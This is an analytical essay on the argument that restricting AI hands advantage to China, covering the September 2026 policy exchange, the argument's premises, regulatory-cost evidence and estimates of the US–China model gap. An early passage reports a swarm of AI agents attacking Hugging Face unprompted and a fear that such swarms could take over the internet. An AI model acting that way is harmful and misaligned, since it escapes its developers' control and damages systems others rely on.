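# The argument that restricting AI at home hands power to rival states: its assumptions and how they have been tested

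## The argument, who makes it and what it assumes

The rival-advantage argument is a common objection to limits on artificial intelligence (AI). Its proponents say that restricting AI development at home transfers power to hostile states, so a country should reject such restrictions. Politicians, companies and lobbyists in the United States use it often, and the rival they name is nearly always China, so it is also called the "but China" argument. A restriction here means any rule or commitment that limits how developers build, release or use AI, whether a legislature imposes it or a company adopts it voluntarily.

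### The exchange of September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asked the AI industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons. The first was that AI systems had begun to do a growing share of the work of building their successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, and that this had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. Amodei feared that such a swarm could take over the internet within six to twelve months. Both reasons reflect a worry about loss of control, in which AI systems pursue goals that their developers and governments did not intend and cannot stop. He proposed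 "pacing" development to give safety work time to keep up with frontier models (the most capable general models at a given time), with checks by outside evaluators and, if possible, China's participation.

President Trump responded the next day, telling reporters that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way because "whoever wins AI wins", as the Associated Press reported in *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). He said the country could have guardrails, but named none. On the Monday he wrote on his social media platform that there was a conspiracy against AI and data centers, and that only China was happy about it. House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN that if Congress rushed to regulate, "we will lose the race to China", according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). He wanted the companies to take the lead on safety instead.

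Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the argument in stark terms in a Washington speech on 8 September, four days before Amodei's essay appeared. "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this," he said, in remarks covered by The Straits Times in *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race*. NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'* quotes him as adding, "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause." After the essay appeared, his response was mostly about legal liability. At a House hearing on 15 September, he urged lawmakers to refuse the liability exemption that he said the laboratories were seeking, according to FedScoop's *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*. Amodei had asked for something different, a narrow waiver covering safety talks between companies, though OpenAI had earlier backed an Illinois bill to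 limit liability. By early October, Bessent had returned to the subject of China. In an interview reported in International Business Times's *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026), he said that the United States must not lose its lead, because it would lose leverage in negotiations with Beijing, and that laboratories worried about their own products should slow down by themselves.

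That last suggestion seems to conflict with the rest. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of advisers on science and technology, made it too, telling Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI to "go ahead" and stop pretending that they needed permission. But if slower progress in American laboratories gives China the lead, it does so whether Congress orders the slowdown or the laboratories choose it. The two positions can be reconciled, since a company that slows down alone does not slow its American competitors and can quickly reverse its decision, while a statute binds everyone and is slow to repeal. Sacks may also have doubted that the companies meant it. Still, the invitation suggests that some of the opposition was to government rules as such, and not only to lost time. By contrast, on the day that Trump dismissed the warnings, Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council,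 called Amodei's moves "pretty sensible" and said that independent access to models could serve as an example for the private sector, as reported in The Business Times' *'Whoever wins AI wins'*.

### Earlier uses, in 2023 and 2025

This reasoning dates back to at least 2023. In March of that year the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organization, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. Amodei was among those who cited foreign rivals as a reason not to pause. He argued in written testimony to the Senate that July, quoted in Gilad Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), that a pause would only hand American power to "adversaries who do not share our values". At another Senate hearing that year, a technology trade group warned that excessive regulation would give an advantage to "authoritarian nations". In his 2026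 essay Amodei defends his old scepticism on other grounds, arguing that the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about how dangerous systems behave, so the extra time would have been wasted.

The argument was then used against much milder rules. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that contained a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. The moratorium was an attempt at pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law. Senator Ted Cruz, who supported light regulation, said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation". In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), Yonathan Arbel and Matthew Tokson collect similar statements from the campaign for the moratorium. A lobbyist said that a "fractured, state-by-state system will only slow us down", and advertisements warned against letting China get the upper hand.

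The Senate struck the moratorium from the bill in July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. Rachyl Jones (2025) noted that it "did not pass" in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC*, a report on Amodei's visit to Washington that December. Later that month Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Pre-emption was still in dispute when Amodei opposed a broad version of it in the follow-up to his September 2026 essay, which Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

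So the same sentence about China has served against a six-month halt to the largest training runs and against state laws that might ask a developer for some paperwork. These would cost very different amounts of time, and it helps to have separate words for them:

- **Conditioning** means letting development go on provided that developers meet requirements such as testing, reporting or outside audit.
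- **Slowing** means deliberately lowering the rate at which capabilities improve, without stopping; this is what "pacing" meant in the 2026 debate.
- **Prohibiting** means forbidding the development of a stated class of systems, for a time or indefinitely.

Most state laws condition. Amodei's plan slows, though its first step, the outside evaluators, is conditioning. The 2023 letter asked for a temporary prohibition.

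### Six premises

Few of the people who use the argument spell it out. Written in full, it has six premises:

1. The restriction slows domestic development substantially.
2. The lead is small enough to lose.
3. The rival does not slow in turn.
4. The rival wants the lead and would use it to harm others.
5. A lead in AI gives power over other states.
6. That harm outweighs what the restriction prevents, and no available measure avoids both.

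The conclusion is that the country should reject the restriction.

Premises 1 to 3 are about time and can be combined in a simple formula. Let *L* be the lead (or gap), which is how many months earlier the leading country reached the level of its rival's best current models. Let *d* be the delay that the restriction causes at home, and *r* any delay that the rival suffers over the same period. The new lead is *L* − *d* + *r*, so the rival overtakes only if *d* − *r* is greater than *L*. Suppose the lead is eight months. An audit requirement that delays the leader by one month leaves a lead of seven. A twelve-month halt that does not delay the rival puts the rival four months ahead. If the same halt also delays the rival by six months, the leader stays two months ahead.

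The rival's delay *r* can be above zero even when its government does not want to slow down, because some of a follower's progress comes from fast-following, which means learning easily from the leader's models, methods and data, and from the leader's proof that something works. One way to do this is distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Bessent told the House committee that distillation was a "polite scientific word for steal", according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. He was complaining about Chinese conduct and did not draw the implication that the more China's progress depends on copying American models, the more an American slowdown would slow China as well. The security consultant John Strand, however, made the usual case for premise 3 to TechRadar, in *Why are US AI giants calling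 for 'Pacing The Frontier'*. He argued that slowing down works only if each side believes the other will slow down too, and that both governments have enormous incentives to keep moving.

Premise 4, which concerns the rival's intentions, is easy to accept too quickly. Bessent told the committee that it matters "whether the good guys or the bad guys have this". Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) gave two reasons for keeping authoritarian governments behind: they could use AI to repress their own citizens and to change the balance of power among nations. Only the second bears directly on what a Chinese lead would do to other countries, since a government can put its own population under surveillance without a lead over the United States. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* argues against Amodei that being authoritarian is an internal characteristic of a country and does not by itself make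 it a threat to others. A rival's desire for the lead can also depend on what the leader does. Arbel and Tokson warn of a security dilemma, in which one state's defensive measures look threatening to another, which responds in kind and leaves both less safe.

How much a lead is worth is a separate question. The largest kind would be a decisive strategic advantage, which would let its holder dominate all rivals. Some writers expect one from superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans at almost all intellectual work. Bessent's claim that nothing else would matter if China pulled away on AI implies stakes about that high. People usually mean something far more modest by leading in AI. In *The Race to What?*, Stefan Bauschard (2026) asks questions that anyone defending premise 5 has to answer: which capabilities the lead is in, how large it is, how long it lasts, and how a marginal advantage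 on a frontier model turns into military domination.

Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, has bluntly defended the first half of premise 6. In ordering AI into military systems, he wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment", alignment being the match between what an AI system pursues and what people want from it. The second half, that nobody can find a way to have both the safety and the lead, gets much less attention. Amodei and Trump disagree about it, though they agree on most of the argument. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (KPBS, 2026) quotes Amodei's warning that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger" and the Chinese state press's description of his essay as a "Cold War playbook". As Sweta Kumari (2026) notes in *AI slow down*, he also accepts that the size of the American lead limits how far democracies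 can slow. But he thinks they can slow within that limit. To protect the lead meanwhile, he would keep export controls, which limit sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to named countries and so restrict their access to compute, the computing power that developers use to train, test and run models.

### What the conclusion needs

The conclusion follows only if every premise holds. An audit that runs alongside training and delays nothing cannot make a country lose its lead, however ruthless the rival. A long lead survives a short delay, and so does a short lead if the rival slows by as much. If the rival would use first place only to sell more software, the harm from losing the lead is commercial. If the rival wants to coerce its neighbors but better models would not give it the means, its intentions are no reason to reject a safety rule. Someone who accepts the premises about the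 lead and the rival may still judge loss of control to be the larger danger, or may know of a measure that keeps both the lead and the restriction.

A defender could object that premise 2 is too demanding. A state might need a lead of several months to make use of it, so a restriction that cut the lead from eight months to two would do the damage even if no rival overtook it. This objection is fair. The argument would still depend on whether the restriction reduces the lead below a threshold, but the threshold would be the minimum useful lead rather than zero. Anyone making the argument would then need to say how long that minimum is and why.

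A weaker version of the argument holds that restrictions do some strategic harm, which should be weighed against their benefits. It assumes that the restriction causes some net loss of time relative to the rival, that there is some chance the rival would misuse the advantage, and that the advantage is worth something. The rival need not overtake, and the harm need not outweigh the benefits of the rule. Even severe critics of the race idea accept something like this. Despite their paper's title, Arbel and Tokson write that American superiority in AI can be beneficial on the margin. They object to exempting AI on that ground from the cost-benefit analysis that every other technology gets. Bauschard also grants that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But the weaker version can justify rejecting a restriction only if the harms and benefits are weighed, and Johnson's remark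 about losing the race skips that step.

The strong version of the argument requires all six premises to be true. If each had an 80 per cent chance of being true, independently of the others, all six would hold only about 26 per cent of the time (0.8 to the sixth power). However, the premises are not independent, since a government that badly wants the lead is also less likely to slow down. More importantly, a one-in-four chance of domination by a hostile power would be reason enough to give up a good many safety rules. A defender can therefore argue from the stakes without claiming that the premises are certain. But people who fear loss of control can argue the same way, and the argument then depends almost entirely on premise 6.

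### The Regulation Sacrifice

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, criticizes a doctrine he calls "Regulation Sacrifice". It holds that every month of extra speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk that oversight could bring, so states should put off regulating until they have an unassailable lead. Other scholars had already disputed whether AI development is an arms race. Abiri accepts for the sake of argument that it is, and asks what else must be true for deregulation to be worthwhile.

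He finds three assumptions. The *durable lead* assumption is that a period of fast, unregulated development creates a lead that rivals cannot quickly close. The *low drag* assumption, despite its name, is that licensing, mandatory testing and disclosure delay developers enough that removing them would noticeably speed up development. The *net security benefit* assumption is that reaching the frontier first adds more security than fast, lightly governed deployment takes away.

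Abiri rejects all three. He cites Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between the answers of competing models, as evidence that leads do not last. The best American model's advantage there over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. He disputes that regulation slows companies down, arguing that clear rules reduce uncertainty for them and their investors, and that environmental standards did not destroy the car industry. He also argues that deregulation harms security by worsening the threats from cyberattacks and disinformation in the near term, biological weapons in the medium term and uncontrollable AI in the long term, an ordering he borrows from Amodei's 2023 testimony. The Arena figures are direct measurements, though they stop in early 2025. The history of car emissions is weaker evidence about companies that release new models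 every few months.

The low drag assumption is close to premise 1, that the restriction slows development substantially, and the net security benefit assumption is close to premise 6. The durable lead assumption exposes a tension between two parts of the rival-advantage argument. The lead has to be fragile enough that a restriction could end it, but also worth a great deal. If leads in AI disappear within months, a Chinese lead should disappear too, and the United States could win back in a year what it gave up. Abiri's figures therefore support premise 2 (the lead is small enough to lose) and weaken premise 5 (a lead gives power over others).

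Defenders can reply that leads are short-lived now but will not stay that way. Once AI does most of the work of AI research, whoever is ahead may pull away for good. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that such recursive self-improvement could create a durable lead, but they doubt it will, because they expect diminishing returns and eventually bottlenecks in hardware and electricity. They were writing in May 2026, before the summer in which Amodei saw progress accelerate.

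Abiri's analysis is also narrower than its conclusions may suggest. He defends oversight, which mostly places conditions on development, against people who want to dismantle it. If well-designed rules delay developers only slightly, that is a strong defense of testing and disclosure, but not of a prohibition, which stops work by design. Because he accepts the rivalry from the outset, he largely leaves aside whether the rival would also slow down and what it would do with a lead.

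### Whose interest the argument serves

Abiri argues that the doctrine persists despite its weak assumptions because it serves powerful interests. Companies want freedom from oversight, and politicians want a simple story. Company documents offer some support for this. In a March 2025 submission to the federal government, OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", complained of burdensome state laws, and proposed a voluntary partnership with Washington in their place. Google's submission described a global competition and asked for federal pre-emption of state laws on frontier models. The argument predates the current technology. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for his 2018 Senate testimony included the point that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

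The charge of self-interest applies equally to companies that favor restrictions. The Straits Times reported in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that Sacks said Amodei's call for a slowdown smacked of "regulatory capture", the bending of rules to favor the companies that are supposed to obey them. Sacks also told the AI chiefs that their motives were not purely altruistic, since they faced massive liability if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. An opinion piece in The Daily Wire in May 2026 accused Anthropic of using real geopolitical risks to justify rules that would cement its own market position. Commercial interest also predicts which part of the China problem a company will stress. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, wants strict chip export controls. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes the chips, told reporters in December 2025 that the controls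 had not slowed China down.

The reply is that a speaker's financial interest does not make a claim false. Whether China would keep developing AI during an American pause does not depend on who profits from saying so, and because there is money on every side of the question, ignoring interested parties would leave few people to listen to. Interest does matter when a claim rests on the speaker's word. Outsiders can measure the gap between American and Chinese models by running them, but they cannot as easily measure how many weeks a testing requirement would add to a release, because the companies that would have to comply hold most of that information. On premise 1, then, a company's estimate of its own burden should count for less than evidence from places where such rules are already in force.

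## How much a restriction slows the country that adopts it

Premise 1 (that the restriction slows domestic development substantially) hardly needs testing for two of the three kinds of restriction, prohibiting and slowing, because both are designed to delay development. The main dispute is over the third kind, conditioning. People on both sides tend to argue about how much money such rules cost, although the premise is about how long they delay development.

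### Four kinds of cost

A rule can cost a developer money, staff time, a delay before release, and research that nobody ever starts.

The financial cost of compliance is the easiest to estimate and probably matters least at the frontier. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites an estimate that complying with the European Union's AI Act costs up to €400,000 for some types of system, which could put a start-up out of business. But *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) puts the cost of a training run of 10^26 operations at around $100 million, and a company that can pay for such a run can also afford to comply.

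Estimates of staff time look similar. From the New World, a newsletter critical of AI regulation, cites Will Rinehart's finding that a single federal reporting rule might take a business up to 1,140 hours, a little over half a year's work for one person. It argues that dozens of such rules across tens of thousands of companies add up to a billion-dollar compliance industry. That would be a real cost to the economy, but only a handful of those companies build frontier models, and their problem is more likely to be a shortage of skilled staff. The engineer who knows how to test a model for dangerous biological knowledge may also be needed for the next training run, and the company cannot hire another within a week.

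A restriction that costs little can still cause a long delay. Project managers call the longest chain of tasks that must follow one another the critical path. Adding a month to a task on that path delays the whole project by a month, while a task off the path can often take longer without delaying anything. Suppose a company spends six months developing a model and 0.1 per cent of its budget on a testing team. If the team tests interim versions during those six months, the finish date does not move. If the law forbids release until a regulator has read the final test report, and the regulator takes two months, the release comes two months late, even though testing still costs only 0.1 per cent of the budget.

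How much that delay reduces the country's lead depends on what the company can do while it waits. If it can use the finished model internally and start training the successor, the wait delays sales but not capabilities. With a two-month wait, the tenth model still reaches the public only two months late, and research stays on schedule. But if the rule also covers internal use, or if the company needs the revenue from one model to build the next, each generation has to wait for the one before. A wait of *w* months per generation then delays research by *n* × *w* months over *n* generations, so a one-month review puts research four months behind after four models. Recursive self-improvement depends on internal use, so this distinction will matter more as recursive self-improvement advances.

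The length of the wait also depends on the regulator. Abiri gives the example of the US Food and Drug Administration, whose median review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months before a 1992 law on user fees to about 9.9 months in the decade to 2022. These figures show that an agency with money and deadlines can do the same kind of review in well under half the time. They leave out the years of clinical trials that come before a review, so they are not evidence that drug regulation is quick.

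The hardest effect of a restriction to detect is the research that nobody starts because of it. When an investor turns down a proposal or a founder decides to work on something else, the loss does not appear in any company's accounts. Economists can only infer it by comparing places or firms that the rule affected with others that it did not.

### An estimate of 1 to 2 per cent, and the objections

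The blogger Scott Alexander tried to estimate the burden of the state and federal safety bills then under discussion in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on Astral Codex Ten around the start of December 2025. The bills mostly required the largest developers to publish safety plans, test for catastrophic misuse and report what they found.

He guessed that METR and Apollo Research, two non-profit organizations that already run tests of this kind, have yearly budgets of $5 million and $15 million. Companies pay higher salaries, so he allowed $25 million for a laboratory to do the same work itself. He expected GPT-6 to cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train, so testing would cost at most about 0.1 per cent of that. People at AI laboratories told him that complexity, personnel and delay would cost more than the tests themselves, and suggested a total of 1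 per cent of training costs. He added perhaps another 1 per cent for the demands he expected next, which were outside audits and a way to verify where chips are.

Alexander then applied this figure to the race with China. If the United States can train a model ten times larger than China's best, a 2 per cent cost reduces that to about 9.8 times. He also equates a tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of one to two years, so a 2 per cent loss would shorten the lead by between three and six days.

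Alexander's figure for training costs is open to question. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) puts individual training programmes for the 2026 frontier in the hundreds of millions of dollars, and projects $1 billion to $3 billion per model for late 2027. Testing that costs $25 million would be 5 per cent of a $500 million programme, fifty times Alexander's starting ratio, though it would be a smaller share of the laboratory's whole development budget. More important, and in Alexander's favor, a reader of the debate pointed out that the leading laboratories, with the possible exception of xAI, already do nearly everything on his list voluntarily. Where they already take a measure, a law requiring it would add only the cost of proving compliance.

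Rohit Krishnan replied in Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*. He agreed with most of Alexander's points but not with the conclusion. His main objection was that no organization can keep safety work separate from its other work. Evaluators need meetings, access and answers, and this "coordination friction" makes a company slower to try things out. He compared it to Facebook's legal department, which he estimated at 2.5 per cent of the staff (about 2,000 of 80,000 people) but thought slowed the business by far more than that. He also doubted that the brilliant 22-year-olds whom laboratories want to hire would enjoy more compliance work. He argued that regulation works like a ratchet, because a sensible first rule creates an apparatus that then grows.

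Alexander replied in the comments at Strange Loop Canon that his multiplication by ten already accounted for friction, and that a further increase would count it twice. Krishnan said he was happy to accept 1 to 2 per cent as an insider's view of the extra cost, but that Alexander was treating friction as a tax when it is a structural limit on speed.

I think Krishnan is right about the units, because the effect of a delay depends on whether it falls on the critical path. A company could spend $250 million, which is one per cent of $25 billion, without losing a day or while waiting two months for a signature. Alexander's informants included delay in a sum of money, and nobody can convert that sum into days without knowing where in the process the delay falls. But Krishnan hasn't measured the delay either. His Facebook figure counts staff, not lost time, and he told a reader that he had triangulated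 it from older numbers and that it includes people who are not lawyers. The point about recruits is also weak. One commenter who knows many researchers in the field said that most of them want to build advanced AI with some care, and that many had moved to Anthropic.

The ratchet is a more serious worry because it concerns rules that do not exist yet. But in two of Krishnan's three examples, finance after 2008 and aviation after the attacks of September 2001, governments tightened the rules after a catastrophe. Alexander uses aviation to argue the reverse, that modest rules now could prevent a disaster that would bring much harsher ones, and the example fits his case rather better.

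Alexander makes an exception for laws that apply to users of AI. Colorado's 2024 act, for instance, requires yearly assessments from institutions that use AI to make decisions about people. He expects such laws to deter small businesses from adopting AI at all, a loss that comparing training budgets would not show.

### What economists have measured in other industries

*The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) studies something close to Krishnan's friction. French labor law places much heavier duties on firms once they reach 50 employees. They must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 per cent of payroll, form a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative. If such duties discourage innovation, firms just below the threshold should innovate less than their size would predict, because a successful invention would push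 them over it.

The economists matched tax records to patents for 182,347 firms from 1994 to 2007 and found that the share of firms with a patent rises with size but dips just below 50 employees. Small firms might differ from larger ones in other ways, so the economists also measured how patenting by 20,640 manufacturing exporters changed when foreign demand for a firm's products rose for reasons unrelated to the firm. On average, a 10 per cent larger market led to about 1.1 per cent more patents, but firms with 45 to 49 employees responded much less.

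Aghion and colleagues used a model of how firms grow to estimate the effect on the whole economy. The model implies that the regulations act like a 2.6 per cent tax on profits and reduce total innovation by 5.7 per cent, enough to lower annual growth from 1.7 to 1.6 per cent. They observed the dip below the threshold, but the 5.7 per cent figure depends on the model. The regulations reduced only incremental patents. Firms near the threshold that still innovated seem to have aimed for innovations big enough to make crossing it worthwhile.

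The study gives Krishnan some support, since a burden that looks small had a larger effect on innovation. The mechanism carries over to AI only in part. Some AI rules do apply above a threshold, usually of training compute, and a developer might keep a model just under it. One way to do so is to train a smaller model and then fine-tune it heavily, a loophole that *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* proposes closing. But frontier companies are far past any threshold that would exempt them, and are unlikely to stay small to avoid an audit. Even if the effect carried over in full, it would be modest. A 5.7 per cent cut in the rate of progress would delay American developers by about three more weeks each year, and at that rate an eight-month lead would last more than a decade.

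Research on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, has found much larger effects. The law took effect in May 2018, applies to anyone who handles the personal data of EU residents, and allows fines of up to 4 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue. Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture capital deals in the EU and elsewhere from January 2014 to April 2019. According to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), monthly deals in EU ventures fell by 26.1 per cent relative to the United States, and the drop was about 31 per cent for ventures that relied more on data. The researchers attributed the decline to cost and to investors' uncertainty about what the various national authorities would accept as compliance.

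The effect on apps was larger still. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and the rate at which new ones arrived fell by 47.2 per cent. The number of new apps that went on to reach 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell nearly as much, so the loss included apps that many people would have used. These figures are the closest anyone has come to counting projects that never started. The researchers also surveyed 650 German app developers, and one in 11 said they had finished an app and then decided not to launch it.

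Both results have a problem with their comparison groups. Johnson (2023), in *Economic research on privacy regulation*, explains that few firms are unaffected by the GDPR, because it covers nearly all of Europe at once and also binds foreign firms with European customers. The app study essentially compares outcomes before and after the regulation. The venture study compares Europe with the United States, but Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, found that investors moved towards ventures closer to home and that American investors did fewer deals in Europe. If some of that money went to American start-ups instead, the gap between the two regions overstates what Europe lost. Koutroumpis and colleagues, whose work Johnson reviews, compared British sectors under more and less scrutiny from the regulator, and found 12 per cent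 less market entry and 13 per cent more exit, which are substantial effects but far smaller than a half.

The harm fell mostly on small and young firms. Johnson reports that the evidence on innovation is mixed. In a German survey by Blind and colleagues, 35 per cent of firms said that data protection rules hampered their innovation, and 4.7 per cent said the opposite. Chen and colleagues found a 30 per cent rise in patents at IT service firms, with a wide margin of error.

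I would draw two lessons from the GDPR for frontier AI. First, the law restricted data, an input that many of these firms depended on. Demirer and colleagues, also in Johnson's review, found that by the law's second year EU firms were storing 26 per cent less data and doing 15 per cent less computing on Microsoft's cloud service than if they had followed the American trend. A cap on training compute or a tight limit on training data could have a similar effect on an AI developer, but a duty to test and report would not restrict those inputs. Second, vague rules with large fines deter investment before any regulator acts, so a badly drafted audit law might delay developers more than a stricter one they can understand.

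### Whether rules can speed innovation up

Some economists expect the opposite effect. The Porter hypothesis, set out by Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde in 1995, holds that well-designed environmental rules push firms to find improvements that recover some of the cost of complying, or even exceed it. The modest version, in which firms recover some of the cost, is easy to believe. The strong version, in which they gain more than they spend, implies that firms were overlooking profitable improvements until a regulator forced them to look.

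Abiri relies on the strong version. He writes that Mark Cohen and Adeline Tubb's meta-analysis of 58 studies confirms that environmental regulations "consistently drive innovation". But the paper's title refers to competitiveness, and Abiri's own footnote describes a finding about productivity, which a firm can raise without inventing anything. He also cites a review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, and his more cautious summary of it fits the modest version. He says that regulation generally has small effects on competitiveness and can prompt innovation in cleaner technologies.

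His other evidence comes from the regulatory sandbox of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which lets firms try out new financial products under supervision. Participants raised 15 per cent more funding, and the sandbox cut the average time to authorization by 40 per cent. But those firms already needed a license, and the sandbox helped them get it faster. This is a good reason to design an AI audit like the sandbox, but it does not show that firms with an audit move faster than firms without one.

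If the Porter hypothesis holds for AI, a testing rule should improve testing first. Clean-air rules produced cleaner engines, and there is no obvious reason why a duty to check for dangerous capabilities would make a model better at mathematics. Safety work may still overlap with work that makes a model more useful. Krishnan regards much of AI safety as ordinary engineering, such as making sure that a model does what the user asked and does not invent facts. Customers pay for that kind of work. To the extent that a rule requires work a company would need to do anyway to sell its product, the net delay could be close to zero, though I doubt that the rule would often speed development up.

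### China's own rules

China offers something like a natural experiment, because since the summer of 2023 it has required companies to complete a security assessment and register before offering a generative AI service to the public. These rules were already binding in January 2025, when David Sacks and others argued that American rules had hamstrung American companies and that China would obviously not do the same. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Abiri cites, calls China's rules "quite heavy-handed", and some analysts in China warned that they might slow domestic firms more than Western ones.

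The clearest case of delay is ERNIE Bot, Baidu's chatbot. By Ó hÉigeartaigh's account, the assessment held it back for roughly six months. Later applicants had an easier time. Eleven companies had approval by early September 2023, less than a month after the measures came into force, and regulators approved more than 40 models in about the first half-year. By March 2025 the register listed 346 services. Abiri says most leading Chinese models got through within weeks once the authorities had standardized the documents. So the first product through a new system may wait for months while officials work out what they want, and judging the policy by that product would overestimate the lasting delay.

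Abiri reports that Chinese developers narrowed the gap on Chatbot Arena between January 2024 and February 2025, and these rules were in force throughout that period. A mandatory check before release therefore does not necessarily prevent a country's developers from gaining ground, though people often argue as if it does.

China's pace under its rules does not rule out a delay, because nobody can observe how fast it would have moved without them. Its developers were also closely following the leaders, which could easily have hidden some delay caused by the regulator, while American chip controls slowed them down. The rules apply to services for the public, so a laboratory can train and study a model while its application is pending. They also mainly control content, and Abiri says the government keeps oversight flexible to avoid holding back development. An American audit requirement might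 be stricter about danger and less flexible in practice. A leading country may also find lost time harder to make up, because it has no one ahead of it to copy.

### The withdrawal of June 2026

The United States also imposed an abrupt restriction on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, covered the episode in October 2026 in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. The article argues that the government now licenses frontier models in practice, although an executive order that June had disclaimed any such requirement.

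Customers lost access to the models for 19 days, which is roughly the longest direct delay the restriction could have caused. Even if Anthropic had stopped all research for that period and no other American company had been near the frontier, an eight-month lead would have shrunk to a little under seven and a half months. The actual delay was probably much shorter, because taking a model away from customers does not necessarily stop its maker from training the next one, and other American laboratories kept working.

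The following months don't show much more about how far the withdrawal slowed AI development. The acceleration that Amodei described in September shows that the withdrawal did not halt the field, but it could also have hidden a three-week loss. Companies can't be cleanly compared either, because OpenAI had initially limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Any damage from, for example, investors growing wary of a product that officials can remove overnight would take more than a few months to appear. The GDPR studies suggest that this kind of uncertainty can matter more than the cost of compliance.

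The episode suggests that officials were willing to accept a short delay. In September the president and his Treasury secretary said the country could not risk slowing down, but three months earlier their administration had taken two of the leading American models off the market for nearly three weeks. Under the June order, developers may also give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. If a company uses those days for final testing it would have done anyway, the arrangement causes almost no delay. If the model is already finished, the public may get it a month late, but research slows only if the next model has to wait as well.

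## How far behind the rival is

Premise 2 is that the lead is small enough to lose. Most estimates that researchers and governments published in 2026 put it between four and nine months. If China kept going at full speed, a six-month halt would erase a four-month lead but not a nine-month one. But the evaluators tested many of the same models, and much of their disagreement comes from how they measure the lead.

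### From scores to months

The lead *L* in the earlier formula is a backward-looking gap, which is what people usually mean by "months behind". Evaluators measure it by giving both countries' models the same benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) defines the gap as *D* − *T*, where *D* is the release date of the follower's model and *T* is the earliest date on which a leading model had an equal or higher score. For GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026, the gap is 3.4 months, measured back to OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

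Estimates of how far a Chinese model is behind depend on the method of comparison, because companies release models only every few weeks or months and scores seldom match exactly. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and gives 151.6 points to Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released in April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level five months earlier, with 153.5 points. GPT-5, with 150 points, is a slightly closer match and came out eight and a half months before Kimi K2.6. Another method is to convert the gap to the top score into months. GPT-5.5 Pro came out three days after Kimi K2.6 and scored almost 8 points more. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, so that gap equals six to seven months of progress. The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese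 AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers to fit a line through each country's best models and compare the lines, which evens out the release dates but can hide a sudden change.

The forward-looking gap is the time the rival will need to match the leader's best current model. It is less certain because it is a forecast, but it is the figure that matters for a halt, since a country that stops today loses its lead when its rival matches that model. The formula *L* − *d* + *r* starts from the backward-looking gap, so it assumes that the rival will make the same progress as quickly as the leader did.

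### The estimates of 2026

From 2023 through December 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. For 2026, the same group compared open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed ones, which stay on their developers' servers. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found that the open models lagged by an average of four months from January to May. The leading open models that year were mostly Chinese, so this lag approximates the gap between the countries, though some American companies also release open models and some Chinese ones keep theirs closed.

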